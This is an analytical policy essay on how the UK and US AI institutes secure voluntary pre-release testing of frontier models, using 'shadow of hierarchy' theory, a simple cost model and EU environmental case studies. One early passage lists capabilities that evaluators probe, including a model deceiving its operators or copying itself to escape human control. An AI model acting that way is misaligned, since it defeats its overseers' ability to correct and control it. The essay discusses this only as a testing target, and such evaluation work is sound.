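# The shadow of hierarchy: how the threat of law supports voluntary AI testing by the UK and US institutes

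## What can the UK and US institutes ask of AI developers, and what can they compel?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test the most capable AI models, often before public release. The companies that build these models, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They give the institutes access voluntarily, since no law in either country requires it. One explanation of such cooperation, which political scientists call the "shadow of hierarchy", is that firms go along with a voluntary arrangement because they expect government to impose rules if it fails. Whether that explanation fits AI testing depends a good deal on what the institutes are and what developers have agreed to.

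Most of the cooperation concerns pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders evaluate a model before its public release, while the developer can still repair it or hold it back. When the British government set up its institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed four things to examine in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Evaluators would ask whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or acquire weapons, what harm it might do to society (by manipulating people, for instance), and how well its safeguards withstand attack. They would also look for abilities that might let a model escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. The department added that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and that the institute would not designate any system as "safe".

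### Two institutes without a statute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the prime minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023 with £100 million in initial funding. In November 2023, the month of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Most testing of advanced models then took place inside the companies that made them, and the department complained that nobody outside could verify the results. It also argued that only governments could run certain tests, because these draw on very sensitive national-security knowledge.

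Peter Kyle, a later technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he presented the new name as a better description of the team's existing work on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the team did not work on freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. According to its *About* page, the institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It is a directorate, an internal division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its website still placed it there when its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* at the end of November 2026. However, the Commons committee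 that reported on the institute that month oversees a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so the departments around the institute seem to have been reorganised.

The American body began with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The US AI Safety Institute launched in February 2024 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science and technical standards, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Trump administration's commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Commerce Department, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Lutnick gave more combative reasons than Kyle had, complaining that past governments had used censorship and regulation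 "under the guise of national security" (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). The centre stayed within NIST and, according to NIST (2025), became industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). NIST now calls the US institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name. The institute made its testing agreements with developers under its two earlier names.

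According to NIST's page for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the centre's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also meant to assess adversary countries' systems and to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That last duty makes the centre unlikely to be the body that threatens developers with regulation at home.

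Both institutes are non-statutory, meaning that no act of the legislature gives them powers to compel. In Britain, one technology secretary founded AISI with a policy paper, another renamed it with a written statement, and a third could presumably close it just as easily. In the United States, a president and the commerce departments of two administrations founded and renamed the institute by order and announcement. NIST does have a basis in an act of Congress, but as a measurement agency, not as a regulator of AI companies.

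In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a law need not give the centre any power over developers, since an act can establish and fund a body while leaving its testing voluntary. But it can settle whom the centre answers to. Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in *AP sources* (PBS News, 8 November 2026) that the White House had recently asked officials of the centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office.

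### How a voluntary agreement works

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements on 29 August 2024, each through a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. A memorandum of understanding is a written record of what two parties intend to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described both as not legally binding, so if either company had stopped sending models, the institute would have had no contract to enforce. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

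British cooperation began more loosely. Before AISI existed, the prime minister announced that leading AI companies had pledged to give the taskforce "priority access" to their systems. In its founding paper for the new institute, the department promised only to seek the same access. AISI has since built up partnerships, and reports that it has pre-deployment access to leading models and close collaborations that give it a privileged view of how companies develop them. It has also announced a new memorandum with Google DeepMind on research.

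Access is central to a testing agreement. Under the 2024 memoranda, the American institute was to receive "major new models" both before and after their public release, according to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Access after release is useful because developers keep changing a model once it is public, and users find things to do with it that no tester tried. But the announcement does not define "major" and sets no minimum period for testing before release, so a developer could have handed over a model two days before launch and still met the published wording.

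Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a commercial model refuse dangerous requests. When a model refuses to help with a cyber-attack, an evaluator learns something about its safeguards but very little about its underlying skill. That skill matters because safeguards fail, and the British department conceded in 2023 that those then in use could not stop determined actors. Testing a version with reduced or no safeguards shows roughly what an attacker would get after getting past them. It is also a lot to ask of a company, which must hand over a version of its product that it would never sell.

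Some tests also depend on government secrets. To judge whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon, evaluators must know what correct help would look like, and governments classify that knowledge. The May 2026 agreements therefore support testing in classified environments. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so the classified work presumably falls largely to other agencies, and NIST allows evaluators from across government to take part. These evaluators give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security experts that CAISI convenes from different agencies.

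The test results go beyond the company that supplied the model. In 2024 the American institute planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. The 2026 agreements are meant partly to give government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of international competition in AI. The British department intended from the start to share findings "as appropriate" with policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public, and Kyle promised in 2025 to share the institute's research with allies. In both countries, this phrase or similarly loose wording lets officials decide which findings to share and with whom.

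If the evaluators find a serious problem, such as an unreleased model that can break into hospital networks with little human help, they tell the developer. The American evaluators can also alert colleagues in other agencies. The published terms provide for little beyond this. NIST writes of "voluntary product improvements". The British department wrote in 2023 that it was developing processes for companies to respond to the institute's findings and act where governments identified risks, but the same document disclaimed all responsibility for release decisions. The developer decides whether to fix the model and whether to release it anyway.

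Governments have published little of this detail. The American agreements are publicly known mainly through NIST's announcements, which name the parties and outline the kinds of access but omit notice periods, procedures for disagreement and any terms on leaving. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders can therefore tell that a developer has agreed to testing, but not whether it has kept to its agreement.

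The institutes do a good deal of testing. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. This total may include assessments after release and other research, which NIST mentioned alongside pre-release tests in the preceding sentence. NIST gave no breakdown by company or stage, so the figure is not a count of 40 models checked before launch. In the UK, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations, but that figure does not show how many the developers fixed.

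### What neither institute can do

Neither institute can force a developer to share a model, delay a release or fix a flaw, and neither can fine one that refuses. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. Among them, the UK has no statutory powers to access models, no power to restrict or halt deployment, and no requirement that developers report incidents to AISI. The committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's. The committee wants legislation, which would have drawbacks as well as benefits, but its description of the current position is hard to dispute. CAISI has no more power over developers, since its mandate covers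 only voluntary agreements and voluntary standards.

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI typically tests such models before release. This time the White House had asked both firms to keep the models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to Politico reporting cited in Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior US official defended it by pointing out that the developers are American companies, and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

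The account rests on unnamed sources, and neither company had answered Kelly's request for confirmation when the article appeared. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in November, nonetheless treat the interruption as established and report that access resumed after 17 days. AISI had no legal means of restoring access sooner. According to the reporting, the White House also made a request, not an order, and the companies put their own government's request first.

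This makes developers' everyday cooperation harder to explain. A frontier developer that takes part in testing gives government officials its most valuable product before competitors or customers have seen it, sometimes with the safeguards removed. It accepts that the findings may be embarrassing and may pass to other agencies and perhaps other governments. If it declined, neither institute could do anything to it. Yet five of the largest developers have signed agreements with the American institute, and the British one had come to expect routine access to new models.

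## How can the threat of a law make firms cooperate without one?

A company may keep an agreement that nobody can enforce because it expects something worse if the agreement fails. Political scientists came to this idea through a more general question about negotiation. Scharpf and Mohr (1994), in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*, pointed out that the textbook picture of democracy, in which a government proposes, a parliament votes and officials obey, leaves out much of how policy gets made. Ministries and coalition partners bargain among themselves, and officials bargain with employers and unions. Scharpf wanted to know when such bargaining leaves society better off. He and Mohr concluded that the methods equals use to coordinate without a superior mostly work poorly on their own, because either the gains are small or reaching agreement becomes too difficult too quickly.

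Yet modern societies coordinate much more than that would predict. In *Games Real Actors Could Play*, Scharpf (1994) attributed this to the settings in which people negotiate, often hierarchical organisations or networks of lasting relationships. Two ministries in dispute, for example, know that the head of government can decide for them, so each has a reason to settle first on terms it can accept. In an earlier German paper, *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen* (1993), he argued that such settings widen the range of joint gains negotiators can achieve and restrain them from settling at the expense of outsiders.

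The same reasoning applies when one of the parties is a company. Börzel (2010) makes this argument in *Governance with/out Government*, crediting it to Scharpf and his colleague Renate Mayntz. A company has no mandate to serve the public, and negotiating takes time and money. The prospect of an imposed rule can lead it to accept an agreement closer to the public interest than it otherwise would, and later makes it less tempted to break that agreement. Business associations seldom have the means to punish members who go back on their word. For this reason, according to Börzel, an industry hardly ever regulates itself unless a government could step in.

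*The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (Héritier and Lehmkuhl, 2008) introduced a collection of studies on this question, most of them about European regulation. By hierarchy, Héritier and Lehmkuhl mean the decisions of legislatures and executives. Its shadow can be an inducement or a threat, in which legislators warn firms of an unwelcome law unless they change their behaviour. Héritier and Lehmkuhl write that such threats have a "probabilistic element", in that a firm's response depends on how likely legislators are to carry out the threat and how they would do it.

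They also distinguish three arrangements that can arise in this shadow. In self-regulation, firms or public bodies outside the legislature make policy without politicians intervening, as when an industry signs a voluntary agreement. In regulated self-regulation, private actors still make policy, but within a framework set by legislation. In co-regulation, public and private actors make the rules jointly. The testing agreements of AISI and CAISI fit none of these exactly. No legislation sets a framework for them, and although one party is a government body, the parties agree on access to a model and make no rules for the industry. The agreements look most like self-regulation with a public partner, so if law puts any pressure on the developers, that pressure comes from the possibility of future legislation.

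Héritier and Lehmkuhl expect government to lose control over firms in two circumstances that seem relevant to AI. One is when the technology is complex, because officials find it harder to control firms whose work they cannot easily follow. The other is when the officials who could act disagree. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) studied a case in which two departments of the European Commission wanted different things from the plastics and paper industries, which made the threat of legislation less credible.

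### Why a weak government gets little cooperation

If voluntary arrangements depend on a government that could impose rules, companies and charities have the least reason to fill the gap where the state cannot make or enforce rules. Börzel calls this a paradox, because those are the places where the public most needs them to do so.

As a government's power to impose rules grows, firms become more willing to cooperate, but the government becomes less willing, because negotiating limits its freedom of action and it could simply impose the rules. A very weak government may also avoid working with large companies, for fear that they will capture it. Börzel concludes that voluntary governance needs a "medium shadow of hierarchy", meaning a government strong enough to worry firms but not so strong that it has no reason to work with them.

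Börzel was thinking mainly of failing and transitional states, but Britain and the United States can also lack the capacities she thinks a credible threat requires. These include expertise, coordination between ministries, and few enough opponents with the power to block a decision. A government can collect taxes and police its streets and still be unable to credibly threaten a single industry with a law, if it doesn't understand the technology well enough to draft one or lacks the votes to pass it. The British government needed the companies' help with testing for much the same reason it would have struggled to write good rules without them.

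Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, question how severe the paradox is, arguing that researchers have consistently overlooked substitutes for the shadow of hierarchy. Börzel's examples include multinational companies in South Africa that invested heavily in fighting HIV/AIDS because the state's inaction hurt their business. Foreign governments, customers and rival firms can also exert pressure. Börzel (2012), in *How Much Statehood Does It Take*, adds that states contribute to governance in other ways besides threatening regulation. Börzel and Risse (2021), in *Effective Governance Under Anarchy*, attribute good government in weak states to fair institutions, rulers whom people accept, and trust among citizens. If they are right, the fact that firms cooperate is poor evidence that a threat made them do so.

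Wolf, Collin and Coni-Zimmer (2017), in *Legitimization of Private and Public Regulation*, hold that even purely private regulation takes place under the shadow of hierarchy, because a state can "at least theoretically" intervene. This definition is so broad that no voluntary arrangement could count as evidence against the idea. To learn anything about AI testing, one has to ask how likely a law is and how much a firm's cooperation changes that likelihood.

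### A simple model of the threat

A small calculation separates these two questions. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates for any real company or bill. Suppose a government is considering a law that would cost a developer L. If the developer refuses voluntary testing, the law passes with probability p. If it cooperates, the law passes with probability q, which is normally lower. Cooperating costs the developer c, which includes staff time, disclosure and the risk of embarrassing findings.

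A developer that refuses expects to lose pL. One that cooperates pays c for certain and still expects to lose qL. It therefore does better to cooperate when c + qL is less than pL, which rearranges to:

(p − q)L > c

The left-hand side is the firm's stake, the expected cost of the law that it avoids by cooperating. Suppose the law would cost the firm 100 and cooperation costs 5, and the law has a 40 per cent chance of passing if the firm refuses and a 10 per cent chance if it cooperates. Refusing then costs the firm 40 on average, while cooperating costs 5 + 10 = 15. The stake is 0.3 × 100 = 30, six times the cost of cooperation, so the firm cooperates.

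The stake also limits what officials can get a firm to do. A firm with a stake of 30 will lend evaluators a model if that costs it 5. If officials also want it to postpone a launch until it has fixed every flaw the evaluators found, and the delay costs 35, it will refuse, even though the threat has not changed. A firm that agrees to testing may therefore still refuse requests that affect its release dates.

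The firm's incentive to cooperate depends on the gap between p and q. Suppose the chance of a law is 90 per cent if the firm refuses and 88 per cent if it cooperates. The law is now more than twice as likely as in the first example, but the stake has dropped from 30 to 2. Cooperating costs 5, so the firm refuses. If the law is certain whatever the firm does, p and q both equal 1 and the stake is zero. The firm then loses 100 by refusing and 105 by cooperating.

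Even a law that is certain to pass may give the government some leverage if cooperation affects what the law contains. Suppose that firms that help the evaluators also get a hearing when officials draft the bill, which lowers the law's cost to each firm from 100 to 80. Cooperation is then worth 20 to each firm, although the law passes regardless. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, a review of research on regulatory threats, observes that companies in such negotiations try to get the regulation they want, or at least something close to it. A firm with this motive is trying to influence a law it already expects rather than avoid one.

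### Threats and assurances

For q to be low, the firm must believe that the government will hold back if firms cooperate. Scholars of international conflict call a promise to hold back an assurance. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a state trying to coerce another must credibly threaten punishment if the target refuses and credibly promise restraint if it complies. If either is missing, coercion is less likely to work. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, reports that strong states succeed in coercing others only about a third of the time, and thinks this is often because their targets expect punishment even if they comply. Pauly studies the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran.

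A government can weaken the assurance by strengthening the threat, a problem that *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) calls the assurance dilemma. A government that publishes a bill, hires people to enforce it and promises voters that it will pass makes the threat more believable, but it also makes the law harder to drop. Suppose these steps raise p from 0.4 to 0.7 and q from 0.1 to 0.5. The law is now more likely whether or not firms cooperate, and the stake has fallen from 30 to 20.

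Nuclear sanctions are very different from a bill on AI, so the comparison is loose. But a legislature probably finds it harder than a single ruler to give assurances. A minister who tells companies he will hold off on legislation if they cooperate cannot bind his successor, and a parliament may legislate after an accident that had nothing to do with the cooperating firms.

The wording of a threat matters for the same reason. Halfteck (2006), in *Legislative Threats*, treats a legislative threat as containing an implicit promise that legislators will forgo the law "if, and only if" the firms do as they ask. A pledge to regulate AI unless companies give evaluators access contains such a promise, but an unconditional manifesto pledge to regulate does not. The unconditional pledge may frighten firms more and still help a testing institute less. A reserve power, which neither institute has behind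 it, can in principle combine threat and assurance, because the legislature has already voted and ministers need only decide whether to use the power against a firm that refuses.

Halfteck's game-theoretic analysis considers how legislators' prior commitments, reputation, and emotional motivations can make their threats credible. A firm has more to fear from a legislator who is angry enough to pass a law despite the political damage than from a calm one who would weigh the damage and drop the bill.

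### Delay, abandonment and preemption

Governments often announce a law and then postpone it. A firm gives less weight to a cost that comes later. If each year of delay reduces that weight by one fifth (a yearly discount factor of 0.8), a three-year delay multiplies the stake by 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. The stake falls from 30 to about 15, which exceeds 5, so the firm still cooperates.

A delay does make the position more fragile. The firm may have to pay for cooperation every year while it waits, and three annual payments of 5 come to 5 + 4 + 3.2 = 12.2 at today's value, which is only a little under 15. The calculation also assumes that the firm keeps believing in the law. If a government postpones a bill twice, the firm will probably conclude that p was never 0.4, so a delay can amount to abandoning the bill even if no minister announces it.

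When a government has nearly given up on a law, a firm may stop cooperating because cooperation no longer lowers the chance of a law by much. Suppose a law would cost the firm 100, and its chance is 8 per cent if the firm refuses and 5 per cent if it cooperates. Cooperating then reduces the expected cost of a law from 8 to 5. If cooperation itself costs 5, the firm stops, but if it costs 2, even this faint threat is enough. A developer that has worked with evaluators for two years, and already has the staff and secure systems, might well have costs that low. If it kept cooperating after the prospect of a law disappeared, that would be weak evidence of how much the prospect had mattered at the start.

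Preemption, in which US federal law displaces state law, has a different effect that depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. If the threat of 100 in the first example comes from state legislatures, and Congress overrides them without imposing anything of its own, p and q both fall to zero. The firm then has nothing left at stake, so it refuses.

If Congress overrides the states but requires developers to submit their models for federal testing, the stake is also zero, because nothing a firm volunteers will change the law it is under. But testing no longer depends on firms volunteering, because an actual law has replaced the threat of one. This works only if the federal duty concerns testing. If Congress instead requires developers to publish safety plans, for example, firms bear a new burden and the testing institute still loses the threat behind its requests.

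This argument assumes that state legislators were watching whether firms cooperated with the federal institute, and would have relented if the firms did. If legislators meant to pass their bills regardless, p and q were equal from the start. Preemption then removes no leverage, because the institute never had any from the state bills.

A proposed override can also serve as an inducement of the sort that Héritier and Lehmkuhl mention. Suppose the override would save a developer 40, and a record of cooperation with federal testers would raise the override's chance of passing from 30 to 50 per cent. Cooperation is then worth 0.2 × 40 = 8 to the developer, more than its cost of 5. Once Congress passes the override, the developer no longer has this reason to cooperate.

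### Free riding

The example so far has only one firm, but a law on frontier AI would apply to all frontier developers, and legislators would presumably judge the industry as a whole. Suppose there are five developers and each affects the odds of a law only a fifth as much, so one refusal raises them by 6 percentage points instead of 30. Each firm's stake is then 6, barely more than the cost of cooperating. With the three-year delay, the stake falls to about 3, which is less than that cost, so the firm refuses.

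The five firms would all be better off if they all cooperated. With the delay, and at today's value, each loses about 20 if everyone refuses and about 10 if everyone cooperates, including the 5 that cooperation costs. But a firm that refuses while the other four cooperate loses only about 8, because it still gets most of the protection they provide. Economists call this free riding. Refusing is better for each firm whatever the others do, so all five refuse and each loses about 20.

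The threat of a law works much better when there are few firms. With fifty developers, each one's stake would be 0.6 even before any delay, and the threat would do almost nothing to make them cooperate. Frontier AI has few developers, which makes the threat more effective.

A government could try to solve this problem by announcing that it will legislate if even one firm refuses. Each firm that expects the other four to cooperate then faces the full gap of 0.3, and its stake returns to 30. But if a firm expects another to refuse, it expects the law to come whatever it does, so its own stake is zero and cooperation can break down. It is also doubtful that anyone would believe the announcement, since legislators would have to impose a law on four cooperative companies because of a fifth.

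In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Manzini (2000) finds that when a regulator negotiates with several firms in a market, the firm most hostile to environmental control essentially determines the outcome. Manzini calls this the "toughest firm principle".

A threat aimed at one firm avoids this weakness. When officials can harm a particular firm, for instance by withholding a contract, that firm bears the full loss from refusing and gets the full benefit of cooperating. The threat can also be much smaller. With the same gap of 0.3, a targeted loss of 20 gives the firm a stake of 6, as much as its share in a law that would cost it 100.

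### What the published models add

Economists have built fuller models, mostly of pollution. The most similar is in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, a 1997 working paper by Segerson and Miceli that became a journal article in 1998. In their model, a regulator and a polluter bargain over how much pollution to cut, knowing that a legislature may impose a law if they fail to agree. The polluter can be an individual firm or an industry representative (Segerson and Wu, 2006). Segerson and Miceli find that with a single firm, some agreement always benefits both sides. A higher probability of legislation generally leads to a larger reduction in pollution, and a high enough probability can lead to the reduction that is best for society, though it doesn't always. With several firms, free riding can make an agreement less likely.

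In their model, the firm chooses how much to do, which is more realistic than the yes-or-no choice in the illustration above. A testing agreement can be generous or thin, and a weaker threat may lead companies to offer shorter access or fewer models long before any of them walks out. But their result that a likelier law brings more cooperation assumes that an agreement takes the place of the law, so q is zero and the gap is p. If legislators might pass a law despite an agreement, a higher probability of a law no longer guarantees more cooperation.

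Segerson and Miceli also take the probability of legislation as given, though companies try to change it. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003) determines both the threatened law and its probability within the model, which includes a lobbying contest in the legislature. Firms may then lobby instead of cooperating. If a firm can cut the chance of a law from 40 to 10 per cent by spending either 5 on testing or 3 on lobbyists, it will hire the lobbyists. A threat that would work on a firm without political connections may not work on one that has them.

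Companies can also act before anyone has threatened them. According to work by the economists Lyon and Maxwell, cited by Álvarez Ugarte, firms may do so when they see opponents organising to ask for rules the firms would dislike. Halfteck's classification includes anticipatory threats alongside explicit and implicit ones. Early action looks public-spirited and may do some good, but it can also weaken the government's bargaining position. Suppose a law would cost a developer 100, and the developer spends 2 on a well-publicised safety pledge that calms legislators and cuts the chance of a law from 40 to 14 per cent. An institute then asks for access to its models, which would lower the chance further, to 10 per cent. Because of the pledge, access would reduce the developer's expected loss by only 4, less than its cost of 5, so the developer declines this more demanding arrangement.

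Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, had already questioned the common view that a voluntary agreement is a cheap way for firms and government to avoid a clumsy law. Lyon suggests that such agreements may instead be weak tools that officials use when political opposition has made the binding measure infeasible. In that case p is close to zero. The government offers publicity and a little technical help because it has nothing stronger, and firms join because joining requires almost nothing of them. From outside, this can look much like cooperation under a serious threat, with a signed agreement and a minister praising the companies, but the companies give up less.

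Halfteck also asks whether legislators should govern by threat at all. The benefits Halfteck describes are practical. Officials know less than the firms they regulate, technology changes faster than statutes, and bargaining under a threat draws out information that a legislature could not easily get otherwise. But a threat also lets a single legislator change an industry's behaviour without a majority, a president's signature or court review. In the 2006 version, Halfteck judged the damage to democracy so serious that legislative threats had no proper use in the long run, and proposed passing actual laws with a delayed start and a built-in expiry instead. Few governments would accept such a sweeping conclusion, but the objection is fair, because a company that agrees to testing under threat has submitted to something like a rule that nobody voted for.

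Álvarez Ugarte is less worried about threats as such and mainly worries about secrecy. In this account, a regulatory threat is any statement or act by which officials with power over a company convey that they want it to change its conduct, even if they never mention a penalty. Officials make many such statements in private, so Álvarez Ugarte proposes making routine contact between officials and companies more transparent. This would also help researchers, because the model's p and q are executives' beliefs, and executives may have formed them in meetings that left no public record. Published bills and speeches give some indication of those beliefs, particularly because, as Álvarez Ugarte suggests, formal steps such as hearings and draft legislation signal a stronger commitment than words alone.

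### Firms that want the law

The calculation above assumes that the law would hurt the firm. Álvarez Ugarte's review makes the same assumption, starting from the generally reasonable premise that companies dislike regulation. But Börzel notes that companies sometimes lobby governments for stricter standards to keep competitors out of a market. A large developer might also prefer one national rule to differing local ones, or want a law that requires less careful rivals to adopt precautions it already takes.

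For such a firm L is negative. Suppose the firm would gain 20 from the law, and that its cooperation would reassure legislators and cut the chance of a law from 40 to 10 per cent. By cooperating, it would give up an expected gain of 0.3 × 20 = 6 and also spend 5 on testing. The threat of a law gives this firm no reason to cooperate, and if anything gives it a reason to let the voluntary arrangement fail. When a firm that sincerely wants legislation hands over its models anyway, it must have some other reason.

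However, developers seldom favor or oppose every kind of law. The same developer might welcome a duty to publish safety plans but fear a licensing system that let officials block a launch. The prospect of licensing would still give it a reason to cooperate with evaluators, but a bill that required only published plans would not.

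## Has the threat of law worked in other industries?

Nearly all the evidence comes from environmental policy, where governments have often asked companies to clean up before passing a law to make them. Héritier and Eckert's study of the European plastics and paper industries follows the theory most closely. Around 2000 the European Commission was considering legislation on waste from both industries' products, and each industry's associations responded with their own recycling commitment. Because both industries dealt with the same regulator at about the same time, Héritier and Eckert could look for other reasons why one commitment performed better than the other.

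They found that the prospect of legislation prompted both commitments but lost much of its force afterwards. Once the associations had forestalled the law, the Commission had little control over how hard their members worked at recycling, and the market mattered more. Paper mills buy waste paper as a raw material, so they had a commercial reason to collect it even without pressure from the Commission. Old PVC, the plastic in window frames and pipes, had far fewer buyers, and midway through its ten-year programme the plastics industry was doing worse than the paper industry.

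The PVC industry did better later. According to Vinyl 2010's *Progress Report 2011* (2011), it recycled 260,842 tonnes of used PVC in 2010, against a target of 200,000 and roughly 40,000 in 1999. A successor programme recycled 771,313 tonnes in 2019, close to its target of 800,000 for the following year, according to the United Nations' *Progress report for VinylPlus*. The industry reported these figures and set the targets itself. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that a commitment fails as soon as the threat of a law recedes. Effort can drop midway through a long programme and recover as the deadline approaches, and companies have reasons besides fear of EU law to meet a target they have publicly accepted. Two sectors are too few to separate those reasons.

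In the companion paper *Self-Regulation by Associations*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) asked whether an industry association always needs a threat to act, or only when its members must share a burden that will fall more heavily on some than others. Cutting carbon dioxide from cars is an unequal burden of this kind, since a company that makes small cars starts much closer to any limit than one that makes luxury saloons.

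### A threat carried out: the European carmakers

In 1995 the European Commission set out to cut the average emissions of new cars from 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre to 120, by 2005 if possible and by 2010 at the latest. Instead of proposing a law, it opened talks with the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA). *The Political Economy of European Union Environmental Governance* (Matt, 2012) reconstructs the talks from documents. The Commission was in a weak bargaining position because it had done no technical studies of its own, so it relied on the industry's figures, and it had no other measure ready if the talks failed. In June 1997 the carmakers offered 167 grams by 2005, a cut of 10 per cent, and the Commission rejected the offer.

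The companies also disagreed with each other. German makers of large cars offered a percentage cut, while makers of small cars insisted on a cut measured in grams. The association needed a target that every member would accept, which Matt gives as one reason its offer was so low. Manzini's "toughest firm principle" would also predict a low offer.

The European Commission had formally promised to "consider the introduction of binding legislation" if the talks failed. In December 1997, the month governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, environment ministers said the Commission should propose a law if there was no satisfactory result by March. The talks were still deadlocked in February, when the Commission repeated the threat. In March the carmakers agreed to 140 grams by 2008. Matt credits the threat, and the timing supports that, although Kyoto had also softened the industry's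 opposition to climate policy and given the Commission its own reason to settle. To get the deal, the Commission put off its goal of 120 grams until 2012 at the earliest.

ACEA's president, Bernd Pischetsrieder, led the push for the offer. He also headed BMW, which made large cars and had a lot to lose from a binding limit. Volkswagen and Peugeot, however, supported legislation. The threat seems to have worked by moving the companies it would have hurt most, which then got the others to join.

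The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) said that the Commission intended to propose a law if the association missed the 2008 target or made too little progress towards it, unless causes outside the industry's control explained the failure. It gave a range of 165 to 170 grams by 2003 as a yardstick for progress. This was a conditional threat of the kind Halfteck describes, with the condition in writing. The Commission obtained the same 140-gram commitment from the Japanese and Korean carmakers, with a deadline one year later. Their home governments had no vote in Brussels, but the companies wanted to sell cars in Europe.

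Between 1998 and 2008 average emissions for ACEA's members fell from 178 grams to 153.3, about two-thirds of the way to the target. The agreement may deserve less credit than this suggests. Emissions had already fallen by 8 grams between 1995 and 1998, or about 2.7 grams a year, compared with about 2.5 grams a year in the following decade. The comparison is crude, because the carmakers were under some pressure from 1995 onwards and the cheapest improvements may have come first. But it gives no sign that the agreement sped up the reductions.

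Progress also varied over time. Matt describes good progress until 2003, a stall from 2004 to 2006, and a fall in emissions of more than 7 grams in 2007 and 2008. The stall came just as environment ministers, campaigners and the European Parliament were losing patience and calling for a law. Matt suggests that this pressure may have weakened the carmakers' motivation, as the simple model of the threat predicts when firms expect a law whatever they do. In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose binding limits, and from then on companies were preparing for the law. They also had other reasons to sell more efficient cars. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, mentions record oil prices and new car taxes based on emissions, and Matt adds the economic crisis.

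Some companies did far more than others. BMW cut its average by 17 per cent between 2000 and 2007, while Volkswagen cut its average by 1 per cent and Porsche's rose by 3 per cent. In 2008 only Fiat and PSA Peugeot Citroën reached the target. The association had made the commitment for its members, and no company had its own target, so a carmaker that did little faced no penalty. It also faced little embarrassment until Transport & Environment obtained the company figures in 2006, because the Commission did not publish them.

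The Commission then carried out its threat. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 grams for new cars and 95 grams from 2020, gave each manufacturer its own target, and charged manufacturers that exceeded their targets. According to the International Energy Agency's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*, the limit covered 65 per cent of a company's new cars in 2012 and all of them only from 2015. Heavier cars got looser targets, and niche manufacturers could choose instead to cut 25 per cent from their 2007 level. Matt finds that carmakers' efforts increased significantly once the law was in place.

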